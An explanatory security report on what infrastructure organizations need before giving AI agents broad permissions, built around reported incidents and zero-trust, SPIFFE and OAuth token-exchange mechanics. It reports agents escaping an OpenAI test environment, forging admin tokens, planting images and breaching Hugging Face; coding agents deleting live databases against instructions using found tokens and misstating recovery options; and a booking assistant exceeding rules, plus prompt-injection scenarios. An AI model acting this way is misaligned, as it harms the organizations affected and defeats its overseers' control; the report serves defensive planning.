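# What infrastructure an organization should have in place before giving AI agents broad permissions

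## Agents, permissions and the four proposed preconditions

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Organizations use agents to fix code, install updates, process invoices and answer customers. This work requires access to real systems. An agent with an administrator's access can change, delete or leak as much as an administrator can, and much faster.

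One proposal lists four things an organization should have in place before it gives an agent broad permissions: scoped identities, fast mass credential rotation, immutable infrastructure and a tested ability to rebuild from a clean state. Engineers developed all four before AI agents existed, to protect against intruders, failing hardware and human error. How well they suit agents is an open question.

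### How an agent gets its power to act

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot access a database by itself. It needs a harness, which *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the place where its commands run. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a connection to the company's ticketing system. The model replies with a request to use one of them, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it. The running program is the agent's runtime. It runs on a laptop, on a server or in a container (packaged software that runs in its own partition of a machine), and a harness does not by itself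 isolate it from anything else there.

An agent's tools connect to other systems, which require a credential: a password, key, certificate, token or anything else that proves identity or grants access. A credential establishes who is making a request and, at best, what that party may do, but not why they are making it. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live customer database with a single request to Railway, its hosting provider. The agent had found an access token in a file on the user's machine. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that its interface honored the request as it would have honored one from an automated deployment script. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It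 Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could also delete data. Nobody had given the agent the token for the job. An agent's permissions therefore include any credentials its runtime can find, as well as those it was meant to have.

Permissions are broad when they let an agent change or read many systems, or any critical one, without a further independent decision. Such permissions can look ordinary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. An agent that administers only the backup store also has broad permissions, because recovering every other system depends on that store.

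Human administrators have held access like this for decades, but OpenAI distinguishes agents from both employees and conventional software. An employee can notice that something looks odd and ask a colleague. Conventional software runs much faster but follows steps its developers set. An agent chooses its own steps at software speed and may take one that neither its developers nor its users anticipated.

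### Blast radius and recovery objectives

Blast radius is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. Suppose a support team's agent may read 50,000 customer records and send e-mail. With no other control, one bad run could mail all 50,000 records to a stranger. If the company's mail system holds every outside message until a person approves it, mass disclosure by e-mail becomes much harder. But the agent can still read every record, and the data may leave by another permitted route, such as a web request. OpenAI makes this point about a similar agent and recommends limiting both the reading and the sending. If the agent can open only the record of the customer whose case it is handling, and can send nothing without approval, the blast radius of one task falls to roughly one customer.

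Telling an agent never to share customer data does not justify giving it broader permissions, because nothing enforces the instruction. PocketOS had written safety rules for its coding agent, and the agent broke them.

The example also shows that once a stranger has read a record, no form of recovery can undo the disclosure, even if the company can restore records that an agent deleted.

The contingency planning guide for federal systems from NIST, the US standards institute, defines two targets for recovering from damage that can be undone. The recovery time objective is the longest a service may stay down. The recovery point objective is how much recent data, measured in time, the organization accepts losing.

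Suppose a booking system has a recovery time objective of eight hours and a recovery point objective of four. Backups run every night at 2 a.m. An agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., and by 11 p.m. staff have restored it from the last backup. The six-hour outage is within the recovery time objective, but fifteen hours of bookings are gone, almost four times the accepted loss. Only more frequent backups, not faster recovery, would have saved any of them. A worked example from NIST, with notional figures, sets recovery times of 12 to 36 hours for the parts of an ordinary office system. Shorter targets cost more, and NIST advises planners to balance that expense against the cost of downtime.

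PocketOS's recovery fell far short of any sensible target. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and the newest backup the company could use was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, within days of the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. How long PocketOS was down is less clear. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives a 30-hour outage in a summary marked as AI-generated. In Crane's post, the thirty hours are the wait for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was by then already operating on the old backup.

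Both objectives also depend on the organization knowing when the damage began, but damage by an agent can go unnoticed. If an agent writes wrong prices into a database for ten days before anyone notices, ten nights of backups also contain wrong prices. The latest usable recovery point is then ten days old, even if the objective was four hours.

### Three ways an agent causes damage

In the simplest case, an agent misreads its situation and makes a mistake that neither it nor anyone else intended, leaving data wrong or missing. This can be ruinous, but the damage is usually confined to what the agent touched. If the logs are intact, the organization can find when the mistake happened and restore the data to its earlier state. Its other systems remain as trustworthy as they were.

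An attacker leaves worse damage. Attackers can steer the agent through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document, e-mail or web page that the agent will read, or they can steal its credentials and act in its name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under an identity that the company trusts. Restoring the contracts does not end such an incident, because the attacker may still hold working credentials or may have altered a server to leave a way back in.

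An agent can also pursue its task past its limits with no attacker involved and no misunderstanding of the facts. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within its payment rules, but nobody authorized it to sign a contract. In a more troubling example from the six agencies, an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime switches off security updates because they cause restarts. Such an agent leaves systems altered, perhaps with a safeguard disabled or a permission widened, and each change can look like ordinary administration.

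A single incident can involve both a mistake and overreach. The PocketOS agent seems to have mistakenly treated what it was deleting as part of a test environment, but it also overreached by searching for a token unrelated to its task. Crane published the agent's written explanation as a confession, but a model's later account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused that behavior.

During an incident, responders may not know which of these they are facing. In *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), Joyner, McCune and colleagues observe that automation without a safety check can change live systems so suddenly that it looks like an attack. They advise engineers to spend their effort on being ready to recover rather than on classifying borderline cases. This seems right for agents too, but until responders can rule out an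 attacker, they have to treat credentials as exposed and systems as suspect. Sometimes the evidence that would settle the question is missing. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The organization then also has to work out what it can still trust, which is often the slowest part of the recovery.

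### The four preconditions

Each precondition answers a different part of that damage.

1. Scoped identities. Every agent has an identity of its own, with access only to named resources and actions and only for a set period. This reduces the blast radius before anything goes wrong, and it draws on zero trust, a security design in which systems check every request on its merits and network location earns no trust.
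2. Fast mass credential rotation. The organization can replace all credentials that may be exposed, and revoke the old ones, in one coordinated operation. Stolen keys then stop working.
3. Immutable infrastructure. Staff never change servers and containers while they are running. They replace them with new copies built from a reviewed definition, so an unreviewed change does not survive the next replacement.
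4. A tested clean rebuild. The organization has shown, by doing it, that it can recreate its systems from a known-good state (a version of software, configuration or data that there is evidence to trust) in an environment that the intruder or faulty agent could not reach.

These preconditions apply mostly to the organization as a whole. Controls such as an approval step before an e-mail goes out, a spending cap or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) apply to one agent and can vary between agents. The ability to replace every credential in an afternoon, by contrast, belongs to the organization. It works the same way whether an agent, an intruder or an employee caused the incident, and nobody can improvise it while the incident is under way. Controls on an agent affect how likely damage is and how far it spreads, while replacing credentials and rebuilding systems affect how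 long it lasts.

Scoped identity belongs to an individual agent, but an organization can assign a scope only if its own systems and its suppliers' systems can enforce it. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but conceded that the easiest path led users to the broadest kind. The practical result for PocketOS was the same as if narrower tokens had not existed.

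Others already recommend putting some of this in place first. OpenAI tells companies to run incident drills before they allow broad autonomy, and the six agencies attach a list of security prerequisites to their guidance.

### Where the bundle came from

The oldest recognizable precursor is the "three Rs" of rotate, repave and repair, published by Justin Smith, who worked on cloud security at the software company Pivotal. Devopedia's *Three Rs of Security* dates the text to 20 April 2016, and it is now on VMware's blog as *The Three R's of Enterprise Security*. Smith was writing about intruders who enter a company's network and watch it before they steal or destroy anything. Such an attack needs time, leaked or misused credentials, and misconfigured or unpatched software. To remove all three, Smith proposed that companies rotate credentials every few minutes or hours, repave every server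 and application from a known-good state every few hours, and repair vulnerable software within hours of a patch appearing. Large companies, by contrast, habitually treated change as the main source of risk and, as Smith noted, could leave a server vulnerable for six months or more.

Smith relied on reasoning and professional experience, without measurements, and admitted a bias towards Pivotal's products. Those products could already repave servers, but Pivotal was still working on automated credential management. By May 2018, the consultancy Thoughtworks had placed Smith's idea under "Assess" in its survey of technologies (*The three rs of security*, 2018).

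The three Rs only partly suit agents. Limiting the time available to an attack does not stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, and repaving a server does not restore the data that was on it. The reasoning applies much better to a stolen agent token, since one that expires within the hour is of little use to a thief. The four preconditions also differ from the three Rs by omitting patching and adding scoped identities.

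Google's book covers most of what the three Rs leave out. Joyner and colleagues start from four sources of failure (random faults, honest human error, software bugs and malice) and look for preparations that help with all of them. They recommend that engineers record the intended state of every system in enough detail to recognize when they have returned to it, have an explicit way to revoke credentials at scale, and find out before an emergency whether they can bring up a second copy of their infrastructure from nothing. Trying this tends to uncover services that cannot start without each other. The insistence on testing also comes from their chapter, where they write that "untested emergency practices won't work when you need them." These recommendations draw on experience at one very large company with unusual resources, although the chapter presents its principles as suitable for smaller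 organizations.

The remaining strand is how organizations recover from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organization's files so that criminals can demand payment. A victim cannot assume that the surviving machines are clean, the backups intact or the network's passwords still secret, so it has to rebuild machines and reset passwords as well as restore files. NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* recommends planning for recovery from attacks in general before they happen, by writing step-by-step playbooks, testing them and improving them. Ransomware victims have had to decide under pressure which copies of their systems to trust, and this is also the hardest decision after a serious agent failure.

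## What agent incidents have demanded of the organizations they hit

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to lock them out, replace its credentials and rebuild servers before it knew whose agents they were. Both companies published technical accounts, so few agent incidents have as full a public record. After two coding agents deleted live databases, their owners had to find a recent copy of the data somewhere the agent had not reached. When a booking assistant interfered with a gym's waiting list, the harm was tiny but surprisingly hard to put right.

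### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of its usual safeguards were off, and the models were supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, and searched for the test answers. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

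On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the internet, and worked from there. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and passed them to the others. The next day, a Saturday, agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had administrative control across several clusters (groups of servers that one piece of software manages together).

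Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions in the whole campaign. The company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own network for about two and a half of those days.

Hugging Face's detection tools connected the warning signs but did not mark the alert as critical, so nobody paged the on-call staff immediately. The company said it lost valuable time as a result, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Staff then shut down the vulnerable dataset service and cut off the agents' internal access. The recorded activity ends on the Monday.

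Those 13 hours matter because replacing credentials quickly does little good if the alert doesn't reach anyone until Monday. A company that can replace all its credentials in an afternoon is well prepared by ordinary standards, but here it would have had to start on Saturday evening to stop the spread. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

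The agents downloaded four private code repositories and read an internal database. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests. As far as anyone has found, they changed almost nothing that customers use. Hugging Face still had to make sure the agents had lost their access and decide which of its machines it could trust.

### Credentials that nobody could fully list

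By 16 July 2026, when it published its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and begun a wider precautionary rotation. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The rotation eventually covered every credential, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, which summarizes a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

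Replacing only the credentials the agents were known to have seen would have been less work, but it would have missed most of them. The agents split stolen material into pieces, then compressed and encoded it before sending it out, so a routine search of the logs found only the fraction of exposed credentials that appeared as readable text. Some agents also left production secrets in public places, where other agents later collected and decrypted them. Locking out the agents did not remove those copies, and only revoking the secrets could make them useless.

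The agents could use some of what they stole to create new credentials. One agent forged a token with signing material from Hugging Face's production systems and used the token to download a 731 MB file from a user's account. Agents also stole a key to the company's private network and used it to register their own devices 181 times, often under new names. Replacing only passwords and tokens would have left the agents a way back in, because they could have kept forging valid tokens until someone replaced the signing key.

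Narrower access would have made the whole job smaller. An internal connection service used one powerful credential for several clusters, and stealing it gave the agents administrative authority in all of them almost immediately. Where Hugging Face had set tighter limits, some of them held:

- Two attempts to enter the main production database failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses.
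- An agent that had obtained one server's temporary credentials could read that server's details, but the cluster refused its requests for secrets and for wider listings.
- Agents proposed a change to the company's code, apparently hoping that the automated build system would run it and reveal more credentials. Execution controls blocked the attempt.

Fairly ordinary access rules stopped these skilled, persistent agents at each of those points. The rules applied to Hugging Face's own services, not to an agent it had deployed. An intruding agent uses whatever identities it finds, so an organization that scopes only its agents' identities leaves its older service accounts open to misuse. Hugging Face afterwards replaced shared access with narrower permissions and blocked its dataset workers from reaching cloud credentials.

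### Why Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure

The disclosure of 16 July said only that Hugging Face had rebuilt its compromised nodes (individual servers in a cluster). Reports of a much larger rebuild emerged with the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), released on 27 July. iTnews reported that the company had rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies of a system's software. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the post-mortem, gave the same figure in an article for SANS, a security training organization.

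The figure of a third is probably accurate, though the two reports of it are not independent. Lee says the people at Hugging Face who handled the incident reviewed the post-mortem. Neither he nor iTnews explains whether a third refers to servers, clusters or computing capacity. The only information on duration is iTnews' remark that the rebuild took longer than expected, so the case gives no recovery time that other organizations could use for planning.

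The agents were taking a hacking test, and they scattered pieces of the test's code around Hugging Face's network. The code was harmless, but it closely resembled rootkits, malicious programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. The rebuild was so large because responders rebuilt every system where they could not tell the difference.

Some of those machines were presumably fine, but rebuilding them was still reasonable because proving a machine clean can take longer than replacing it. This only works for an organization that can rebuild quickly. If rebuilding each system takes a week, staff have to investigate first and rebuild only the machines where they find a problem. In the meantime, they either keep suspect machines running or leave the service down.

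The incident was also unusually hard to investigate. The logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text from the agents, along with actions the agents had repeated after already succeeding. When Hugging Face submitted attack data to leading commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and reported doing in hours what usually takes days. The team was also lucky that it could recover logs from the agents' outside base and that the agents had left encryption keys behind.

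Lee concludes that rebuilding from known-good images is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. That seems right for deciding what to do with a suspect server, but some investigation is still necessary. Hugging Face had to find and close two flaws in its dataset service, or the new servers would have been open to the same attack. It also had to determine whether it had passed anything harmful on to customers, so it inspected every code repository the stolen tokens could reach and compared its published software with the expected versions. It found no unauthorized change that had reached customers. Such a comparison requires a trustworthy record, made beforehand, of what the software should be.

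The agents had also created highly privileged workloads across 11 servers, set up so that they could return after someone deleted individual copies. The software that runs a cluster automatically replaces missing copies of the company's programs, which is a large part of the appeal of immutable infrastructure. If an intruder gains the rights to define what should be running, the software will replace missing copies of the intruder's programs too.

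The Cloud Security Alliance describes mass credential rotation, immutable infrastructure, and AI-assisted timeline reconstruction as the playbook that worked. In the press release for the post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) tells security leaders to reduce standing credentials within the week, test rapid recovery from known-good images within the month, and bring agent identities into their access management within the quarter. These measures cover all four preconditions in some form.

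The alliance's support is informed by a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders and input from more than 50 security leaders. But it rests on one recovery, at a company whose engineers run large numbers of servers for a living, and nobody knows how Hugging Face would have fared with slower rotation or hand-built machines. The press release also sets out a schedule for organizations that already run agents, without requiring them to hold back permissions until they have finished it.

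### OpenAI's two clean-ups

OpenAI had to repair its own systems twice because the first repair failed. On 26 June, agents in an evaluation gained administrative control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity caused an outage. Responders then found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 8 July, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had rebuilt Artifactory and tightened access to it.

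Evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt service, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected service in a few days, which roughly meets the preconditions. But the new copy of Artifactory had other undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI had put similar agents back to work on the same kind of task. The leaders of the response also hadn't understood that agents were using the service to communicate with one another. A clean rebuild removes whatever an intruding agent left behind, but it doesn't help much if the organization then runs similar agents again.

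Agents obtained Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. Six days later, agents running on a different model came across the key material, and code for using it, in a part of the service's storage that required no login. They forged a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. As OpenAI observed, agents that can generate fresh administrator credentials don't need to keep a hidden program on the machine. Rebuilding the server with the same key would therefore not have kept them out.

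These agents went on to take administrative control of a research cluster and reached tokens for the service where OpenAI stores its secrets. An alert on 19 July set off the second response. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, stopped six of their workloads and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used as a message board. OpenAI reinstalled the servers it knew to be compromised and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its managed cloud environment, the database and the storage.

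This time it also changed the conditions under which agents ran. It blocked the evaluation, cut off outbound network access from the research environment and later removed Artifactory from that environment. By 23 July it had reported that all workloads on that family of research models were shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

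None of the four preconditions covers that last step. An organization may know how to replace every key and server it owns and still have no quick way to stop every copy of an agent and keep it stopped. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an independent emergency shutdown for the riskiest agents, and OpenAI's first clean-up is a good reason to add one to the preconditions.

Another episode on OpenAI's side exposed a risk in rebuilding from known-good images. Beginning on 9 July, an agent tricked Artifactory into storing an image chosen by the agent under the name of a trusted one. Any system that then requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but if it had happened during a rebuild, the rebuild would have installed the agent's software. Stored images therefore need the same protection from agents as backups do.

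On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another provider, and they asked Hugging Face to rotate them. Hugging Face had already rotated two. The overlap helped the companies realize that they might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had cut off the agents a week earlier, having received no warning from the company running them.

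### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for its users. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, when it had been told to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent used its normal access, which included the live database because Replit did not yet keep development and live databases separate.

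Replit kept copies from which a user could restore a project, but the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not bring the database back. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data within days of the deletion. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. An agent that has just deleted data is a poor source of advice on whether the data can be recovered, and a practice restore beforehand would have shown Lemkin that rollbacks worked.

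PocketOS was in a worse position in April 2026. By Crane's account, Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so the agent deleted both with one request, using a token it had found, and left only the three-month-old copy. Crane described helping rental firms reconstruct missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data by means that only it had as the hosting provider.

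Both owners recovered their data, but only because a provider had kept a copy that they had not tested themselves. Neither credential rotation nor immutable infrastructure would have prevented or reversed the loss, since no intruder still held a key and no server's integrity was in doubt, though PocketOS did need to revoke the token to prevent a repeat. Neither owner had narrowed the agent's permissions beforehand or, as a fallback, kept a recent copy that those permissions could not reach. Railway has since changed the interface so that deletions take effect only after a delay, a simple safeguard that works even when an agent's access is much too broad.

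### A lost place on a waiting list

The smallest case comes from Australia, where ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The country's signals and cyber security agency relayed the report on 11 August 2026 (ASD, 2026).

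A backup is a clumsy remedy for this kind of harm. If the gym restored its booking system from the previous night's copy, the customer would be back on the waiting list, but every booking made since then would be gone. The gym needs a log that records who was on the list and who removed them. It also needs to notice the removal before the class takes place, so a recovery time objective of a few hours could easily be too long.

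The gym could not have given this agent a scoped identity either, because the agent was working for one of its customers. But the gym could have made its system enforce the booking rules, so that no customer's account could reserve too early or alter someone else's entry. ASD's notice does not explain whether the assistant exploited a flaw or used a function that the system had left open. It recommends that organizations with online services scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

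### When someone else deployed the agent

The organization an agent harms is not always the one that deployed it. PocketOS and Lemkin had chosen to use the agents that harmed them, but Hugging Face, the gym and the car rental firms that lost their bookings had not. In October 2026, Anthropic also reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

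This limits what an organization's own preparations can do for other people. Credential rotation, immutable infrastructure and clean rebuilds mostly protect whoever has them. Even if OpenAI had been excellent at all of these, Hugging Face would still have spent July replacing keys and servers. A deployer can help outsiders by confining its agents, stopping them quickly and telling the people affected. Hugging Face recovered because of its own preparations, and it would have needed them even if it had never deployed an agent.

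The table below compares each harm with the four preconditions. Each entry is a judgment based on the assumption that the measure was in place and working properly in the systems that suffered the harm. For Hugging Face and the gym, "scoped identities" therefore means tight limits on their own service and customer accounts. The entries for Hugging Face are the least certain.

| Harm | Scoped identities | Fast mass credential rotation | Immutable infrastructure | Tested clean rebuild |
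|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: agents gain control across several clusters | Limited: one stolen credential would not have opened them all | Limited: it ends access, but had to start within hours to stop the spread | No effect: the flaws were in the reviewed software | No effect on the spread |
| Hugging Face: agents copy private data | Limited: less data within reach | No effect on data already taken | No effect | No effect |
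| Hugging Face: servers it can no longer trust | Limited: fewer servers within reach | No effect | Limited: replacement discards unreviewed changes to a server | Limited: it settles the doubt without proving each server clean |
| OpenAI: agents forge administrator access on 19 July | No effect: the signing key could create an administrator | Prevented, if OpenAI had replaced the signing key after the theft | No effect | No effect without a new signing key |
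| Replit: agent deletes a live database | Prevented: no permission to change live data | No effect | No effect | Limited: a restore returns the data |
| PocketOS: agent deletes live data and backups | Prevented: a token for web domains could not delete data | No effect, unless the stray token had already expired | No effect | Limited: a recent copy elsewhere would have cut the loss |
| Gym: agent removes a customer from a waiting list | Prevented, if the system had enforced limits on each account | No effect | No effect | No effect in practice: a full restore would erase newer bookings |

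## Scoped identities and zero trust

Scoped identities would have prevented three of the seven harms in the table above and limited three more, a better record than any other precondition. Those entries assume that the scopes are enforced. To enforce them, an organization has to establish which program is making each request and for whom, decide whether to allow it, and ensure that the system holding the data refuses any request that isn't allowed. Zero trust is the design that combines these steps.

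### From a guarded perimeter to a check on every request

Company networks traditionally put their defenses at the edge, and anyone who got past them could reach a great deal. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* calls the area behind such defenses an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport terminal, where all passengers who have passed security are equally trusted. In 2004, the Jericho Forum publicized the case against relying on the perimeter, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name zero trust.

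A zero-trust system is designed on the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network. It checks access as close as possible to each resource to keep the trusted zone small, so permission to use one system doesn't give permission to use another. Each grant lasts for one session and covers only the access the task needs. The decision to grant access can depend on the time and on the requesting machine's identity, condition and recent behavior.

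NIST divides access control among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any credential for the session. A policy enforcement point sits in front of the resource and lets requests through or blocks them. Together, the engine and the administrator form the policy decision point.

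### One request from start to finish

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an invoice agent to process invoice 4471, a bill for €1,840 from a regular supplier. The agent must read the invoice, look up the supplier and submit a payment. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how existing standards can handle such a request. Six engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and four security companies wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

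First, the agent's runtime has to prove what it is. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, lets it do this without storing a password that a thief, or the agent, could find. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how this works in SPIRE, a program that implements the standard. A central server keeps a register of identities and the properties a program must have to receive each one. On every machine, a small helper program first proves to the server which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it presents an identity document from Amazon, which the server checks with Amazon. When the agent's runtime later requests an identity, the helper queries the operating system for details about the runtime, such as which user account it runs under. If the details match the register, the runtime receives a short-lived certificate and private key, which SPIRE replaces automatically.

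The certificate proves which software is running, but a correctly identified agent can still behave badly, for example by misreading an invoice. SPIFFE also relies on other tools to stop a malicious program from stealing other programs' credentials. That isolation may fail when an agent can run commands on the same machine as its harness, because the commands may be able to read the harness's keys. Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must never have access to credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot extract them. The harness therefore has to hold the credentials and attach them to requests.

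The agent next needs authority for this task. For this, the draft relies on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give software limited access without handing over a password. The clerk signs in to an authorization server and approves the request. The runtime authenticates with its own credential and receives a token that identifies both the clerk and the agent.

The clerk made the request in plain language, so a person or program has to turn it into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to do this but don't specify the method in their draft. If the agent's own model draws up the list, an attacker who can influence the model can also influence the list. The authorization server therefore needs an upper limit on the permissions it grants, and the agent must not be able to change that limit.

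The clerk's approval may still produce a token that works for several systems. OpenAI recommends exchanging a task's token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the procedure. The harness sends its current token to the authorization server, along with the name of the target system and the scopes it needs there, such as permission to submit a payment. The server checks whether this agent may act for this clerk and, if so, issues a new token for the payment system. In the standard's main example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

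The standard leaves important choices to whoever runs the server. It permits both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the token names only the clerk, so the payment system's log will show that the clerk made the payment. Under delegation, the token also names the agent, which an organization needs if it wants to know afterwards which payments its agents made. The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Every scope in a token applies at every system the token names, so if the harness requests "read" for the supplier database and "write" for the payment system in a single token, that token can also write to the supplier database. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

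The enforcement point in front of the payment system now sends the request to the policy engine. The engine's information shows that the invoice agent is acting for an accounts clerk, that clerks may submit payments, and that €1,840 is below the limit for extra confirmation. For an invoice of €18,400, the authorization server could have withheld the token until the clerk confirmed the payment on a phone. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a click in the agent's own window would be enough only if the server turned it into a grant that other systems can verify.

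Finally, the payment system has to check that the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for this system and sufficient for this action, and then apply its own rules, such as paying only the bank account already on file. If it passes part of the job to other internal services, it should not forward the agent's token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a transaction token instead, which fixes details such as the amount, so a thief who finds one in a log file cannot reuse it for a larger payment. The IETF (2026) text of the draft also requires a tamper-evident log of who asked, which agent acted, what it requested and how the system decided.

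### What a thief could do with each credential

A quicker way to set up the same agent is to give it an existing service account, which is an account for software rather than for a person. Suppose the company already has one that its nightly reports and its expenses system use. Its password never expires, and it carries these scopes:

- `invoices:read` and `invoices:write`, for all invoices
- `suppliers:read` and `suppliers:write`, for all suppliers, including their bank details
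- `payments:create` and `payments:approve`, for any amount
- `mail:send`, from the finance department's address

Under a scoped identity, the agent receives three tokens for the clerk's task:

- `invoices:read`, for invoice 4471 only, valid for five minutes
- `suppliers:read`, for this supplier only, valid for five minutes
- `payments:submit`, for one payment of up to €1,840 to the account on file, valid for 60 seconds

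| What a thief might try | With the shared account's password | With all three scoped tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Every invoice the company holds | Invoice 4471 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Any supplier's | Not possible |
| Move money | Create and approve a payment to any account | Submit the payment the company already owed |
| E-mail customers or staff as the finance department | Yes | Not possible |
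| Come back tomorrow | Yes, until someone changes the password | No |
| Blend in with normal activity | Easily: three programs share the account | Less easily: the log names the agent, the clerk and the task |

The comparison slightly understates the risk of a scoped identity, because a thief may steal more than the tokens. A thief who copies the runtime's private key can request new tokens in the agent's name until the certificate expires. One who controls the runtime can collect the tokens for every incoming invoice, and after a month may have read thousands. Even then, the thief cannot change bank details or approve a payment, because the agent never had permission to do either. The authorization server must also authenticate whoever requests a token exchange. Jones and colleagues point out that otherwise anyone with one stolen token can exchange it for others.

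### Where scopes fail

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn of the "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with few rights manipulates into using its greater rights. NIST's zero-trust guide had already raised this concern about software agents that help run security systems. It added that such agents may need only a key for tasks that would require a stronger login from a human administrator.

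Delegation can help when a user asks an agent to do something the user isn't allowed to do, but not when the instructions come from a document. In the agencies' scenario, an insider gets an update agent to delete the firewall logs. A token naming the insider would have let the log server refuse the request because the insider was outside the privileged IT group. But if a supplier hides text in an invoice that makes the agent pay it twice, every token in the chain correctly names the clerk and the agent. None names the supplier, so the policy engine has no grounds for refusing the second payment unless somebody wrote a rule against duplicates.

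Tokens can also be stolen, and a bearer token works for anyone who presents it. SPIFFE advises using certificates where possible, since a certificate is useless without its private key. But many networks place proxies or load balancers between programs, and these often end one protected connection and start another, so the runtime's certificate does not reach the receiving program. In that case, the runtime can sign each request with its private key, which makes a copied token useless on its own. A short lifetime limits the damage from plain bearer tokens, but revoking the clerk's original token does not automatically revoke the payment token obtained by exchanging it.

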